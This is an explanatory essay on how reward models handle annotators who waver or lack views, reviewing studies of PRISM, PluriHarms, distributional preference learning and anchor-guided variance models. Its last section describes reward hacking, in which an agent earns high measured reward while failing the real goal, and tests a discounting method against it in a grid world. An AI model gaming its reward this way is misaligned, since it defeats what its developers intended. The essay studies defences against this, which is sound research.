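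Asking the same people again does distinguish them. Someone who is torn repeats her answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while someone who is sure always repeats it. If 20 annotators were all torn, the chance that none of them changed her answer would be about 1 in 54,000. More generally, if V is the variance between people in their probability of choosing A,

repeat rate = 0.58 + 2V

V is 0 when everyone is equally torn and 0.21 when everyone is sure. The formula assumes that people neither remember their first answer nor change their minds before giving their second.

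Some annotators may also have no view. Suppose 40% are sure of A and the other 60% flip a coin. A still gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the choices, and 70% of people repeat their answer when asked again. The reward model learns the same lead of 0.85, even though everyone with a view prefers A.

These cases call for different responses. If each person is torn, A is a reasonable answer to give everyone. If people disagree with each other, always giving A fails the same 30% of users, so the assistant should find out which answer each user wants. If the sample is small, developers should collect more answers. If most annotators are answering at random, developers should find a way to leave those answers out.

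### What the comparisons recover

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. They take the share of comparisons that each answer in a pair wins, and prove that training finds the scores whose predicted shares are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is larger the worse one probability distribution predicts another, and pairs that are compared more often count for more.

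If some set of scores exactly fits the shares of comparisons that answers win, training will recover those shares, given enough data and a flexible enough model. It will not recover the reasons the answers win.

Sometimes no set of scores can match people's choices. Suppose 70% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 30% rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. In the logistic model, a 70% win rate means a score gap of about 0.85. If A leads B by 0.85 and B leads C by 0.85, A must lead C by 1.7 and beat it 84% of the time. If all three pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and A beats C 76% of the time. More data would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't bring them closer to 70%.

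Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when no scores could fit, and by 2.8 when some could. They show that scores always fit if the winning and losing answers come from independent processes, such as one system that writes good answers and another that writes poor ones. They warn that scores may not fit if someone creates the winning answer by editing the losing one.

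With limited data, scores are easier to learn if the gaps between answers are large and the comparisons cover the differences that will matter later. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82.2% of the time, while models trained on two safety datasets were right 74.0% and 74.8% of the time. The correct answers came from another reward model, not from people, so the figures are weak evidence of how well these models would predict human choices.

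The difficulty with small gaps is worse for human feedback, because people also waver most on close calls, as they did when choosing between kidney patients. Developers therefore need the most data on close calls, since each answer provides the least information there.

### Are the answers preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They sort annotators' responses into four kinds and illustrate them with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated replies from language models. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. In each example below, one annotator rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once.

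| Kind of response | Example | Ratings | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact, caused by a confusing task or a careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
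| Genuine preference, possibly still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the counts don't show how common each kind is among all responses. They also classified the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 greetings and pleasantries as non-attitudes. The person who rated "Hello" may also have been confused about the scale.

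The researchers propose four checks for future data: having an annotator rate the same item at different times, the same request in different words, the same pair in the opposite order, and different items that involve the same value. They take changes over time as a sign of non-attitudes, changes with wording as a sign of constructed preferences, and changes with order as a sign of carelessness. None of these checks would catch an annotator who consistently misunderstands a word such as "helpful", as Mara might misunderstand "quiet". To find such an annotator, the researchers would have to compare how different groups use the word or interview people about it.

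In the existing PRISM data, the same annotator's ratings of two nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In a robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs, the figure was 55%.

For the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. It included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, but 16.7% of the time, a person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, but 7.9% of the time, a person rated it more than 15 points less harmful than the milder one.

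One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The average ratings for the reactor pair differed by about 15 points, so annotators may have seen a real difference that the researcher missed.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

The paper's main finding is that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Changes this large would matter a great deal for safety training, but both figures need explanation.

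Here, inconsistency doesn't mean giving different answers to a repeated question. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / expected variance of a random group of her ratings

An annotator who carefully separates mild privacy prompts from serious ones may have perfectly stable judgments, yet she has a higher ratio than an annotator who rates all privacy prompts alike.

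The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The result for majority verdicts comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%.

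The analysis shows that the choice of annotators can shift the labels in a particular direction. Less consistent annotators generally rated prompts as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65), so adding more people like them wouldn't cancel out the difference. Developers also couldn't easily screen them out in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. But the analysis doesn't show that the stricter annotators were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

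### Is inconsistency just a weak preference?

Random-utility models, such as the logistic choice model, can treat inconsistent choices as a weak preference plus noise. If an annotator chooses A 75% of the time, the logistic model gives a preference for A of ln 3, or about 1.1. Developers can add parameters to account for less reliable annotators or harder items. On this view, a good noise model will handle all four kinds of response, so developers don't need to sort them.

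Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences but not for non-attitudes. They also reply that variation can come from features such as wording and order, which the reward model should not learn.

Suppose the 60% of annotators with no view choose the longer answer instead of flipping a coin. A now gets 100% of the choices when it is longer and 40% when it is shorter. The reward model learns to favour length, although nobody in the example values it. Developers could add a term for length to their noise model, but they would first have to suspect the problem, and the term might also remove a real preference for detail.

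The reply is convincing when each question has one wording and each person answers it once, because no noise model can recover a distinction that the data don't contain. With repeated and reworded questions, a richer random-utility model could probably make many of the same distinctions, and the two sides would then disagree mostly about terminology.

### Asking again

Showing annotators some items more than once directly measures their own uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

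They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone whose answers are close to random but not to measure her reliability precisely. An annotator who is torn 70–30 would repeat her answer 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one who answers at random. An estimate from 20 repeats will often be wrong by 10 points or more, so it can't reliably distinguish the two. Pooling many annotators' repeats would still show how common wavering is overall.

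*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a small example of such a test. 87 people compared answers to their own past questions. For each question, a language model wrote one answer with access to stored facts about the person and one without. Ten people returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better.

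The second figure is close to the 58% in the example, but the two aren't quite comparable because these participants could also say that the answers were about the same. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance in a sample this small. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, which made up 291 of the 673 judgments in which someone preferred one answer. This probably gave them cleaner data, but the model can't learn much about weak preferences from data that exclude them.

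A more common test of reliability, which compares random halves of the judgments, can't detect wavering. If everyone were torn 70–30, two large halves would still agree almost perfectly. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments this way and found a reliability of 0.966 for unlabelled adverts and 0.975 for labelled ones. This is good evidence that the average is stable, but not that each person was sure.

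### Letting people say they can't tell

Annotators could also report their own uncertainty. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments, or 18%, were "about the same". This answer can mean that the annotator has compared the options and values them equally, or that she doesn't know which she prefers. A reward model should treat only the first case as evidence that the two options' scores are close.

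A separate "cannot tell" option would let her make the distinction. If the 60% who were choosing at random selected it, the developers would see that everyone else preferred A. Survey research on non-attitudes suggests that many people would use such an option. Allowing incomplete preferences would serve a similar purpose. But neither *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* nor Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether a "cannot tell" option improves a reward model. Some annotators might also choose it to avoid difficult comparisons, so developers would still want to repeat some items.

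### Scores with a spread

A reward model can also represent uncertainty in its output by giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced this approach, distributional preference learning, in 2024. They wanted to account for hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), their method can detect when hidden context matters and make a language model less vulnerable to some attempts to get around its safety training.

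In a common version, each answer's score follows a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. An ordinary reward model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together, but this one can also widen their spreads.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the scores and spreads, just as choices alone couldn't separate θ from β. They prove that two extra labels per answer can determine it, if each label records whether the answer's quality exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer exceeds 0 with probability 84% and 1 with probability 50%, its quality has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If the first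 probability is 69% instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2.

The method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. But the threshold labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the results don't show that the spreads match any person's uncertainty.

Other versions allow more complicated distributions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a small set of reward functions that together explain conflicting judgments, without requiring information about who made each judgment. In the 70% example, seven out of ten functions could rank A higher. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lets a score's distribution have several peaks, and finds that several peaks appear more often when human ratings are strongly divided.

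Several peaks can come from opposing camps or from one person answering differently each time. The annotator who rated the same reply about Kanye West 87 and then 54 could produce two peaks by herself. These methods represent variation in the labels, but if each person answered only once, the labels don't show whether that variation is within or between people. Developers could tell the two apart by recording which annotator gave each answer and asking annotators some questions twice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that annotators' identities are often missing.

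### Discounting doubtful rewards

Even a good estimate of uncertainty does little if the system ignores it when choosing what to do. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a way to use it. Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward while failing at the real goal. In Singha's method, the agent ranks its actions by

μ / (1 + λ(α × σ_m + β × σ_h))

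Here μ is the average of several estimates of an action's value, σ_m is how much those estimates disagree, and σ_h is how much the annotators disagree. The numbers λ, α and β set how cautious the agent is. With Singha's settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action with μ = 4 and σ_m = σ_h = 1 scores about 1.3, so the agent would prefer an action certain to be worth 2.

In a small grid world, some squares gave a tempting reward but were bad by the true standard. On the largest grid, the discounting agent visited these traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the standard learner's roughly 4,290. In a separate comparison, there were 13.5 trap visits when the agent measured both its own uncertainty and annotator disagreement but discounted for neither. Discounting for its own uncertainty alone reduced this to 4, for annotator disagreement alone to 9, and for both to about 0.

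This is weak evidence about human feedback, because the three annotators were simulated and Singha made one of them especially erratic at the traps, which gave the agent a warning where it needed one. If all three had confidently approved of a trap, σ_h would not have helped. The paper also reports an average gap of only 3.2 between the reward the agent observed and the true reward, but the averages it gives for the two, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

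The formula also works poorly for negative values. An action with an estimated value of −4 and the same spreads scores about −1.3, so uncertainty makes a probably harmful action look better. Adding the same constant to every reward can therefore change which action the agent prefers, which is a problem for RLHF because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary.

The σ_m term covers the model's uncertainty, but σ_h mixes disagreement between people with each person's uncertainty about their own views. It measures the spread of ratings across annotators, so an answer that 70% of people love and 30% hate can get the same discount as one that everyone is unsure about. To discount only for people's uncertainty about their own views, the agent would need several ratings of the same answer from each annotator.
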